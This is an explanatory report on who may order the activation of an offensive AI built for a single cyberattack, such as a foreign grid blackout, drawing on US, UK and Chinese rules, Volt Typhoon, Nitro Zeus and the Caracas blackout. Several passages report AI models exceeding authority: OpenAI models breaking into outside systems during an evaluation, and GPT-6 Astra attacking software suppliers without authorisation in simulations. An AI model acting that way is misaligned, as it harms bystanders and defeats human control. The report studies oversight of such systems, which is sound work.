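# Who may activate an AI built for a single attack, and what can check that decision

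## What the system is and what activating it means

A single-purpose offensive AI is a system that its makers have prepared, through its training, tools, target data and permissions, to carry out one hostile task, such as blacking out part of a foreign power grid. A government, a military command, a company or a faction inside any of them can hold such a system ready for months before someone decides whether to run it. No published law appears to govern that decision specifically. The nearest rules come from the older fields of cyber operations and nuclear command, and they apply only partly.

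In a hypothetical case, state A holds a system that can cut power to one region of state B for 48 hours. Cutting the power would be a cyber effects operation, which disrupts, damages or destroys systems rather than only collecting information. Five officials control the system: the head of government, the defence minister, the commander of A's cyber forces, the head of the intelligence service that broke into B's grid operator, and the technical director whose unit stores and runs the model. Under A's rules, only the head of government may order the attack.

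Activation authority is the recognised right to order activation, and here one person has it. Custody means physical or technical possession of the system, its model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and its access to the target. In state A, the technical director has the weights and the intelligence chief has the access. The controlling group is everyone who can in fact decide whether the system runs, with or without a legal right to do so. All five officials belong to it, since each can start the system, help to start it or hold it back.

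The head of government is the only person legally entitled to order the system's activation, but cannot carry out that order. Running the system takes at least two people, and the technical director and the intelligence chief can together black out the region without an order.

Real operations already separate custody of a system from authority over its use. In August 2026, US officials said that a private front company with Chinese government funding had supplied the tools of QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, the company assembled the relay network and the scanning software, and officials cut off access to the group's two main platforms by seizing three internet domains. A custodian can therefore lose part of the system to a foreign court order, whatever its own government wants.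 ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reported that two months later, US and allied agencies made similar claims about another Chinese firm, Integrity Technology Group, which they said builds tools, hosts infrastructure and also breaks into networks itself.

### "Single-purpose" describes the set-up, rarely the model

The model inside such a system will usually be a general one, which can be used for defence or attack. Two exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, show both uses. In a two-week exercise that it described in July 2026, AISI used a range of leading models to hunt for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic model of the same general kind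 attacked simulated networks because the testers had directed it to and given it network access. The two exercises drew on much the same skill but differed in the task, the target and the permissions.

Governments seem to be buying on this basis. Just Security's August 2026 analysis, *AI-Cyber Operations*, describes Pentagon agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that opened the way to using their models on classified systems. It also cites press reports that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy its Mythos model for offensive operations. The agreements and press reports suggest that a state wanting a dedicated attack system would start from a commercial general model, though they don't prove that such a system exists.

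State A might give the model extra training on the control software that B's grid operator uses. The tools let the model send commands. The target data include network maps, stolen credentials and a list of substations. The permissions determine which machines the system may access and whether it may change anything or only look. With a different substation list, the system would black out a different region. If the credentials and some of the tools were replaced as well, it might attack a water utility or state A's own parliament.

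Anyone who can edit those parts can retarget the system, and so belongs to the controlling group even if no organisation chart shows it. An approval for "the system" means little unless it specifies the exact configuration. Retargeting still takes work, because a new target needs its own access and reconnaissance, and the reconnaissance can take far longer than editing a file. Switching to a different region served by the same grid operator would be easier, and is probably the case to worry about.

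### From building to recall

An attack of this kind has six stages: building, gaining access, arming, activation, running and recall. The decision to attack is made at activation, but harm can begin well before then.

During building, engineers adapt the model and test it against imitations of the target. Someone may steal the weights at this stage. A test can also become an attack that nobody ordered. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of outside parties during a cyber evaluation that the company had tried to contain. Just Security's analysis treats the episode as a warning for deliberate operations.

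Pre-positioned access is a hidden foothold in a target's network that an attacker gains before any decision to attack. The best-documented example is the access gained by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. In a 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI assessed that the group was preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict". It had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept some footholds for at least five years.

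CISA and its partners expressed high confidence that this is preparation, based on the group's choice of targets and pattern of behaviour, though nobody has published an order to attack. Volt Typhoon typically enters through an exposed device such as a firewall, obtains administrator credentials, studies the network and then does almost nothing except return to keep its access valid. It probably took the central password database from three of one victim's servers over four years, and it took another victim's database twice in nine months. In one confirmed case, the intruders had reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second.

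Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos, went further in a briefing early in 2026. According to press coverage that SoylentNews reposted, he told reporters that a group closely matching Volt Typhoon had got "inside the control loop" of US utilities, and that what it learned there was useful only for disruption. Dragos sells protection to utilities, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat. He also described a division of labour that matters for custody, in which a separate group that Dragos calls Sylvanite breaks in first and then hands over the access.

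Defenders have disrupted Volt Typhoon but not stopped it. US authorities took down one of its relay networks, the KV botnet, in December 2023. By then the group had begun to build another, which researchers at the telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that the operators ran their traffic through chains of hijacked routers and office equipment, used some of the devices for a single session, and then restored them to their original state. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) relays lead researcher Michael Horka's remark to CyberScoop that the group could put together a new chain "in less than two minutes", and his warning that the data do not cover all of the group's activity. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly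 built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the activity had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

The access stage is risky for state A even if its head of government never intends to attack. If B's engineers find the foothold, they will probably conclude what the American agencies concluded about China, and B may respond to an attack that nobody has ordered. A careless command inside a control system might also cause an outage.

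Arming gives the model the access it needs for the attack. Staff load current credentials and target data and set the permissions so that one further act will start the attack. A mistaken or unauthorised start then becomes much easier, because a single person may be enough to cause harm that would previously have required work by several people. A's information about B's grid is also fixed at the time of arming, so it gradually goes out of date.

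Activation is the act that lets the system begin affecting its target. That moment is obvious for a missile, but activating an AI system that is already in B's network and refreshes its own stolen passwords might only require changing a permission from "read" to "write". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) considers 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, collected by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. One is that attack is a "lesser included case of espionage", which roughly means that access good enough for spying is often good enough for sabotage. If that holds, officials who have ordered the system to "maintain access" to B's grid could cause a blackout by changing one setting, and the people who control that setting matter more than the wording of the order.

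While the system runs, it is supposed to stay within its scope, which is the targets, effects, methods and period that the activation order permits. In the invented case, the scope is one region, a loss of power and 48 hours. Recall authority is the right to stop the system after activation. Stopping the software does not by itself restore power. State A may need a working route into B's network to undo what the system did, and B's engineers will be closing every route they can find.

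### What AI can do on simulated networks

The best public measurements come from AISI's cyber ranges, which are imitation networks for testing attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network. AISI estimates that this would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model.

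A newer version of the same model did better a few weeks later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This range is the most relevant to power grids because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier version had got stuck on the range's ordinary office-IT sections, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

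Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. AISI also made the task easier than a real attack. It gave the models initial access to small networks with no active defenders, and it did not penalize them for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

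The alarms matter a lot for a system whose owners want secrecy. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate benchmark from June, found leading AI systems "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied widely from run to run, they struggled with long chains of steps after the break-in, and they left warning signals when defences were active. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also judged the attacks of current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. But the Centre published that view in March 2026, before Mythos Preview, and it may be out of date.

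Some features of the tests may understate what state A could do. AISI capped the computing budget per attempt and expects that a larger one would have raised the scores. The models also worked alone, whereas state A would add experienced operators, a replica of B's equipment and access that its spies had maintained for years. Sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch brought no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* discusses this argument. It is fair evidence about what criminals and amateurs do with a public model, but weak evidence about a government that deliberately holds its system back.

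None of these results measures a blackout. A real grid has protective equipment, staff who can switch things by hand, and physical links that can carry a failure into the next region. Finishing "Cooling Tower" does not show that a model could cut power to one region and no other, keep it off for 48 hours and then let it return. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but that a senior energy official thought intruders were probably already waiting in infrastructure networks. The five officials in state A would have to rely on their own tests for all of this, and the technical director who would run them has the most to gain from a good result.

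### Compared with a missile and with human hackers

| | Missile | Human-run cyber operation | Single-purpose offensive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs a factory | Needs more trained people | Needs a copy of a file, plus access |
| Shelf life | Years, with maintenance | As long as the access lasts | As long as the access lasts |
| Deniability | Low, since a launch is visible | High at first | High at first |
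| Speed once under way | Minutes to hours | Limited by the operators | Limited mainly by the network and the model |
| Choices after release | Few | Operators make them | The system makes them |

The most obvious difference from a missile is that someone can take a copy of the model's weights while the original owner keeps the model too. Anyone content with capabilities a few months behind the best doesn't need to steal a model, because some developers publish their weights. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, and that Moonshot later released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary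 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British institute and its American counterpart, still placed it well below the leading models. A rival faction in state A could therefore replace the model fairly easily. The foothold in B's grid would be harder to replace, so the intelligence chief's share of custody is probably the scarcer one.

A can also lose its access to B's networks over time. Volt Typhoon had to keep stealing new credentials from networks it had already entered, and one software update by B could undo years of A's work. During a crisis, the five officials may be told that the system works today but might not work on Friday. That is a poor reason to attack, but it could persuade them. The owners of a missile in a silo don't face the same pressure.

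Deniability is real but easy to overrate. Bloomberg Law's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) covered an advisory in which CISA and partner agencies called hijacked relay networks a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" to connect. But Lumen says it first spotted Silent Train in late 2023, almost three years before it published its findings. State B may likewise know about A's foothold for a long time and say nothing. Deniability can also work at home, because an AI system needs fewer people than a team of hackers, so fewer people can tell a minister or a court what happened.

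Lohn considers the propositions that cyber conflict moves at network speed at the tactical level and more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Gaining access to a target may take years, while the attack itself may take minutes. Nearly all the time for argument therefore comes before activation, and a rule that lets an official object "during the operation" may leave that official no time to do so.

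The remaining issue is the choices made after release. A missile flies to the coordinates its crew entered. Human operators choose their steps as they go, and one of them can notice a hospital on the same power line and stop to ask. An AI system also chooses its steps, but it may act too fast for anyone to ask, and it can go beyond its instructions. In simulations that AISI published in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. If operators lost control of such a system on a real target, the consequences could include damage to bystanders, interference with their own side's other operations and escalation into open military conflict, according to Just Security. Suppose the quickest route A's system finds to the substations runs through a maintenance contractor that also serves a hospital network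 in a third country. A human team would probably ask the commander before using that route, but the system will take it unless someone in state A thought to forbid it before activation.

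## Who may order an attack on a foreign power grid

In the invented case, state A's rules let only the head of government order the blackout. An American president almost certainly has to approve an attack on that scale too. This is hard to show because the rule that would settle it is secret, and because the approval an attack needs depends on how officials categorize it. The United States is still the best place to start, since a leak and several published statutes reveal much of its approval process.

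### From the president to Cyber Command

The main statute is 10 U.S.C. 394, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It requires the defence secretary to prepare for operations in cyberspace and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", to conduct them in defence of the United States and its allies. Congress recognised this power in general but left the executive branch to decide who authorises an operation. The statute's definition of a clandestine operation covers one authorised by either the president or the secretary, and another clause states that nothing in the section authorises any specific operation.

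A law of December 2022, printed in the U.S. Code as a note to section 394, sets out the chain of authority more plainly. The president must first determine that a foreign power is waging an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks in cyberspace" against the government or critical infrastructure. He may then authorise the secretary, acting through the commander of US Cyber Command, to operate in foreign networks to deter those attacks or defend against them. Volt Typhoon's footholds in American utilities might not qualify, because the group has mostly kept its access and waited, and lawyers could dispute whether that is a campaign of "attacks".

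Cyber Command is the US military headquarters for operations on computer networks. Its commander manages global operations day to day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each run a component beneath it. In autumn 2026 the commander was General Joshua Rudd, who also directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. In state A those two jobs belong to two officials, either of whom could hold the attack back, so an American controlling group would have one fewer person able to object than state A's.

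The defence secretary can also direct Cyber Command without any visible decision by the president. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections* described a memo of 22 September 2026 in which the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the command to apply its existing authorities against foreign interference in American elections. The public cannot tell from this what those "existing authorities" allow.

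### What the 2012 directive reserved to the president

President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in 2012, and Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it the following year. It is no longer in force, but it is the most detailed American approval rule that is public. Two of its provisions would have required the president's approval for an attack on a power grid.

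One rule in the White House directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* required specific presidential approval for any cyber operation "reasonably likely to result in 'significant consequences'", including loss of life, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, serious harm to its foreign policy and serious economic impact on it. The rule covered spying as well as sabotage. A 48-hour regional blackout would almost certainly have met the test. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites reports that 26 people died in Venezuela's nationwide blackout in 2019, as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. Most experts blamed that blackout on decayed infrastructure, but patients would depend on the same equipment in a blackout caused by an attack.

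The weak point in this requirement was that the head of the agency planning the operation also estimated its consequences, so the official who wanted to go ahead decided whether the president had to be asked. This hardly mattered for a regional blackout, since nobody could plausibly predict minor consequences, but it mattered more for small preparatory steps, such as sending a test command to one substation or changing a foothold's permissions from read to write.

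The White House directive also required the government to obtain consent from any country where it expected an operation to have effects. A target would never agree, so an attacker needed an exception, and both exceptions available for offensive operations required the president's approval. He could approve a military action that the defence secretary then ordered, or grant an exception himself on the advice of a committee of senior officials. A third exception, for self-defence, covered only defensive operations.

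Mazetti and Sanger wrote in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (2016) that only the president could authorise an offensive cyberattack, just as he must approve the use of nuclear weapons. PPD-20 contains no rule that broad, but its requirements on consequences and consent come close to it for an attack on an unwilling state, so their summary is fair for an attack on a power grid.

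The comparison with nuclear weapons makes the president's control sound tighter than it was. PPD-20 let commanders use any cyber operation "specified in a military action approved by the President" if they had coordinated it with other agencies beforehand. A president who approved a war plan containing a grid attack had therefore approved the attack, and the directive set no expiry date for that approval. Officials were supposed to consider an operation's methods, but PPD-20 tied the president's approval to its likely consequences. If planners later replaced the plan's human operators with an AI system, a general could have argued that the old approval still covered the new system.

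PPD-20 also let the defence secretary act in an emergency without waiting for the president's approval. He could do so only to stop an imminent threat or an attack under way. The action had to be non-lethal in intent, limited in size and duration, and unlikely to have significant consequences. He also had to report it to the president as soon as feasible. Blacking out a region of another country would not have met those conditions, even if officials had called it defensive.

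The whole directive applied "except as otherwise lawfully directed by the President", so it did very little to restrain him, though it did restrain the officials below him. It also gave him a say long before any attack. The defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA had to draw up a list of foreign systems worth preparing to attack and submit it for his approval.

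### What the Pentagon gained in 2018

President Donald Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018, and CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* covered the dispute that followed. Critics said the old process needlessly delayed operations, while defenders said it made officials think through the repercussions of an attack. Borghard and Lonergan, two researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, noted that the timing suited a more independent Cyber Command, which had become a full combatant command that May.

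The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is classified, so outsiders depend on descriptions of it. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that it "allows for the delegation of well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense", as quoted in the Potomac Officers Club's *White House Releases Document Governing US Cyber Ops Policy*. Delegation here means that the president gives permission in advance, so the secretary can approve an operation without going back to the president. A White House cybersecurity official said in 2019 that the new process was much quicker and gave "more authority to the people who need to actually make those decisions", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. Members of Congress waited more than a year to read the memorandum, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives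 Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

It is unclear from these descriptions whether the secretary could approve a blackout. According to press accounts from 2018, the delegated power covered operations below the use of force, or below the level of death, destruction or significant economic harm. If that is right, the secretary could approve wiping a hacking group's servers, but the president would still have to approve a regional blackout. This is the most plausible reading, but it relies on anonymous officials' descriptions of a secret text.

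The Biden administration reopened the question. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* summarised the National Security Council's objection that, outside combat, the military may not deploy any other weapon system without White House approval. NSPM-13 also reportedly appeared in a 2020 draft executive order, never issued, that would have directed the Pentagon to seize voting machines. The episode suggests how people close to a president might look to use a secret authority for purposes its drafters never intended.

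Representative Mike Gallagher argued the other side in May 2022, when he urged President Biden to leave NSPM-13 as it was. He said it gave the Pentagon "speed and agility" in time-sensitive operations, which he considered an essential deterrent (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher*, 2022). That argument is reasonable for taking down a criminal's server before it moves, but much weaker for a power grid, where gaining access takes months or years and a president can decide in an afternoon. Access can vanish overnight, which would be Gallagher's best reply, but a president can still keep the decision by approving a plan for that case in advance.

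The White House has not published the result of the review, or the approval rules in force at the end of 2026. Most of what it has published since then concerns its willingness to attack. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to use "all instruments of national power" against adversaries, and TechRadar's *American Power will finally stand up in cyberspace* noted its favourable reference to the raid on Venezuela. At the start of September, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was preparing its own strategy, which would emphasise offensive operations and AI. An August memorandum on private companies bars officials from approving company operations likely to kill, cause serious injury or amount to a use of force, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign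 criminal networks* (2026). Because that limit applies to companies, it gives little indication of what the secretary may approve for Cyber Command.

Forces further down the chain of command have begun using AI agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that his command was building a workforce of AI agents to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* quoted him as saying that all of their work had "a human in the loop" for now, and that his headquarters was reviewing daily and weekly what to let them do alone. The person who checks the agents' work doesn't necessarily have the right to order an attack, and the president, who does, may never hear how many of the steps the agents choose. Headquarters staff could hand more of the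 attack to the system without changing who has the authority to activate it.

### Military operation or covert action

Everything so far assumes that the Pentagon calls the attack a military operation. The alternative is covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* gives the legal definition as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition excludes traditional military activities.

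A covert action needs a presidential finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must normally be written before the action starts. If there is no time to write one, officials must record the president's decision when he makes it and produce the written finding within 48 hours. A finding can't authorise something an agency has already done. The secretary can't sign one, however much authority the president has delegated to him.

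A secret blackout seems to fit the definition of covert action very well. Congress largely removed that difficulty for the Pentagon in 2018, when it added a rule to section 394 of the U.S. Code that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity. Such an operation falls outside the definition of covert action, so it doesn't need a finding. The same attack can therefore require different signatures:

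| How officials classify the act | Who must approve it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection, including a foothold | The agency, under its own procedures. PPD-20 added the president if significant consequences were likely | The main purpose is to gather information |
| Clandestine military operation | The president or the defence secretary, depending on classified rules | It belongs to an approved military plan, deters or defends against attacks, or supports information operations |
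| Part of a larger military action | The president approves and the secretary orders | The attack is in the approved plan |
| Covert action | The president, in a finding | The government means to hide its role, and no exclusion applies |

State A's attack could move through several of these rows while its code stays the same. A's intelligence service first plants the foothold as intelligence collection. The cyber commander then adopts it as preparation for a possible conflict, which section 394 also treats as a military activity. If A's leader later wants to cut B's power as a warning in a trade dispute, the lawyers would have to decide whether that is a military operation to "deter" B or a covert action.

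Section 394 sets limits. An attack for commercial advantage would be hard to describe as defending the country, and the statute does not let the secretary ignore the president's rules. But "deter" is a broad word, and the officials who apply it are usually the ones proposing the operation. A rule that decides who must sign based on how an operation is classified works only if someone other than the sponsor can challenge the classification.

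### Nitro Zeus: an attack prepared and never ordered

American plans against Iran fell under two of these labels at once. Under a plan called Nitro Zeus, the Pentagon prepared to disable Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if diplomacy over its nuclear programme failed and a war began. Intelligence agencies separately planned to send a computer worm into Fordo, an enrichment site deep inside a mountain. Mazzetti and Sanger reported both plans from interviews with officials and participants, including some from research for the documentary *Zero Days*. The White House and the Pentagon declined to comment.

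Nitro Zeus was a military contingency plan, whereas the Fordo attack would have been a covert action, which the president could authorise even without a conflict. The procedure available in peacetime was therefore the more formal one, which required a finding. Congress narrowed the difference between the two procedures in 2018 by recognising military cyber operations "short of hostilities" in section 394. The Pentagon could now argue for attacking a target like Fordo as a clandestine military operation.

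Preparation for Nitro Zeus began under George W. Bush and grew in 2009 and 2010, when Obama asked General John Allen at US Central Command for a detailed military plan on Iran. At its height it involved thousands of people, cost tens of millions of dollars and put electronic implants in Iranian networks. Cyber Command would have carried out the attack, but an NSA unit called Tailored Access Operations had to get into the networks and stay there. Custody and authority were divided much as in state A, since other people held the tools and the access but only Obama could order the attack.

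The president never gave the order to attack Iran's power grid, and the government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal. Mazzetti and Sanger don't say what happened to the implants, and an Iranian engineer who found one could not have known that the plan had been shelved. By reserving the order for himself, the president kept the power on in Iran, but he did not remove the risk that comes with hidden access.

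The planners had a "sketchy" picture of how Iran's networks connected, and they warned of significant effects on civilians if they had to cut large parts of the grid. They also said turning a power grid off was easier than restarting it. A 48-hour blackout like the one state A's leader might order would have required precision that these planners doubted they could deliver.

Obama's advisers wanted Nitro Zeus partly because they feared that Israel would strike Iran and draw the United States into the conflict. They wanted to give him an option short of full-scale war. A president with such an option is less likely to bomb a country, but perhaps more likely to attack it in some other way. The Iranian case doesn't show which effect is stronger, because diplomacy succeeded and Obama never had to choose.

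### The Caracas blackout

The nearest thing to an acknowledged American attack on a foreign power grid came on 3 January 2026, when US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and parts of the city lost power. Trump told a press conference afterwards that the lights had been "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects".

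No official has publicly named the person who approved the blackout. Cyber Command told Axios that it was proud to support the operation and ready to execute the orders of the president and the secretary (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*). Most likely, Trump approved a raid plan that included cutting the power, and Hegseth passed the order down. The blackout would then have been part of a larger military action, with no finding and no separate approval for attacking the grid. This is an inference from the chain of command, and no order has been made public that could confirm it.

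Officials haven't confirmed that hackers caused the outage, either. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* relayed the strongest claim, which unnamed officials made to the *New York Times*. They said that the United States had used cyber weapons to cut the power and interfere with air defence radar, and that the hackers could also restore the power. Axios reported some circumstantial evidence. One infrastructure expert said the power failed only in areas where the raid took place, and videos showed the lights going out at once, without the flicker of a rolling blackout. But Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, pointed out in the same article that Trump's and Caine's remarks didn't prove that hackers had done it. A spy or a Venezuelan accomplice could have thrown a switch by hand.

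The evidence of physical damage is much better. From 5 January, videos and photographs showed bullet holes, blown doors, wrecked equipment and leaking oil at two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar. Later footage showed damage at a third, at the Fuerte Tiuna military base, where some fires were still burning. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in wars, confirmed the locations and found signs of heavy weapons and explosives, though it reported no civilian harm. The experts who reviewed the footage for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* agreed that this damage could have caused the outages by itself. One of them, Patrick Miller, asked why a force that was going to shoot at the substations anyway would also need a cyberattack.

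Reports of how long the power was out disagree:

- The unnamed officials said that the disruption was brief for most residents and that the hackers could restore power within minutes, but that some neighbourhoods near the base where US forces captured Maduro were dark for up to 36 hours (SecurityWeek).
- Several affected substations were working again within two hours (Axios).
- Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer and digital rights advocate now in Spain, said that few areas lost power at all, and that those that did were without it for a couple of hours (CyberScoop).

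People have drawn opposite conclusions from the two-hour figure. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, told Axios that bombed equipment "wouldn't come back on right away", so a quick recovery suggested hacking. The experts CyberScoop consulted thought an outage from a cyberattack alone would have lasted minutes, so a couple of hours suggested physical damage. The duration doesn't establish either cause. Most likely, a cyberattack briefly cut power in some districts, and gunfire or explosives caused the long outages near the base. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, described that sort of sequence, in which a reversible cyberattack helps the missiles get through.

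Graphite bombs, which short-circuit power equipment, may also have played a part. The RUSI commentary treats them and radar jamming as part of the operation, and a cyberattack as only a possible part. It also argues that the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks before the raid, and that using this access for a large attack would have risked exposing it. Whoever approved the blackout therefore probably had to decide whether it was worth the risk of losing a source of intelligence. Under the American arrangement, one general would have been responsible for both the attack and the source.

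None of these accounts attributes any part of the blackout to an AI system. The attackers might have secretly used AI for reconnaissance or planning, but there is no public evidence that an AI carried out the attack. Montgomery called the Caracas grid "an easy cyber target", poorly defended and short of money, so the case is also a poor guide to what an AI could do elsewhere. On the question of authority, it mainly shows how little a government has to reveal about an attack it acknowledges. The president took credit for the blackout, but the public still doesn't know who approved the method, what the order permitted or which part of the government turned off the power.

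### Ministers in London, a military commission in Beijing

In Britain, ministers make the decision. The National Cyber Force, which the government announced in 2020, combines staff from the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The defence secretary answers for the ministry and the foreign secretary for GCHQ. Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows a secretary of state to authorise acts abroad that would otherwise expose an intelligence officer to legal liability at home. For a military operation, ministers instead use the royal prerogative, the executive power they exercise in the Crown's name.

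So the label matters in Britain too, but the statute doesn't require the head of government's signature. If GCHQ proposed state A's blackout under section 7, the foreign secretary could lawfully sign without the prime minister. The foreign secretary would almost certainly tell the prime minister first as a matter of political practice, but the Act doesn't require it. Britain therefore requires formal approval one level lower than PPD-20 does and leaves more to cabinet convention.

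On paper, very few people stand between Xi Jinping and the Chinese military's hackers. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. In April 2024 China dissolved the branch that had run its military cyber units and set up a separate Cyberspace Force directly under the commission.

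The constitution doesn't specify who approves an individual cyberattack, whether a commander can receive that power in advance, or what happens when a civilian agency has the access. The last gap matters because the Ministry of State Security also conducts hacking operations and is outside the military chain of command. Private firms hold some of the tools, as the QTFY case showed. Xi's system is so centralised that a decision as serious as attacking a grid would probably go to him. But this is an inference from how China's leadership generally works, and there is nothing comparable to PPD-20 to check it against. Foreign governments that find a Chinese foothold have to guess whose order would activate it.

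### Where Autonomous Warfare Command would sit

The United States may soon add another headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 and which would be led by a four-star officer. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described its job as "building and providing" autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. Most of what Hegseth said about it concerned cheap drones.

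If Congress creates it as a unified combatant command, AutoWarCom would report to the defence secretary alongside Cyber Command, one of the 11 existing combatant commands. It would have no authority over Cyber Command and no evident role in approving a cyberattack. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November, which says the command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to "deliver persistent combat power". This wording is mostly about supply, and none of it concerns attacks on computer networks.

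If the command did build software for a grid attack, it would, like state A's technical director, hold the system but have no right to use it. It would still have influence. As the supplier, it would decide which limits to build in, who receives a copy and whether the stop control works, and a president choosing whether to attack would depend on its account of what the system can do.

The phrase "combat power" leaves some room for a larger role, because a headquarters can both buy equipment and fight with it. Cyber Command, for example, runs operations, and Congress gave it enhanced control over its own budget in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to have "service-like authorities", or powers like those the Army or Navy has to equip and develop its forces. The memo set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for discussing such powers with Congress. The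 target date for the command's initial operational capability is 1 October 2027.

Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but the memo also covers the case in which Congress doesn't act. The secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the passage Vincent quoted from it. Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has, so he couldn't use this route to give the new command a decision that belongs to the president. He might be able to let AutoWarCom run systems as well as supply them, within whatever NSPM-13 or its successor allows him to approve, and the public might not learn of it unless another memo leaked.

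## One leader, a delegated commander or several people who must agree

American rules give the authority to attack a power grid to the president and to a few subordinates who may hold his permission in advance. Nuclear planners have argued about that arrangement since 1945. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a Senate committee that their arguments all center on an "always/never dilemma". A country must always be able to fire its nuclear weapons when its leader properly orders it, even after a devastating attack, because a rival that thinks it could disable the arsenal has a reason to strike first. The weapons must also never go off by accident or without authority.

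Measures that keep nuclear weapons usable when needed can conflict with measures that prevent their mistaken use. If lower commanders may fire on their own, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused officer might start a nuclear war. Locks on the weapons reduce that risk, but they add another way for a proper order to fail.

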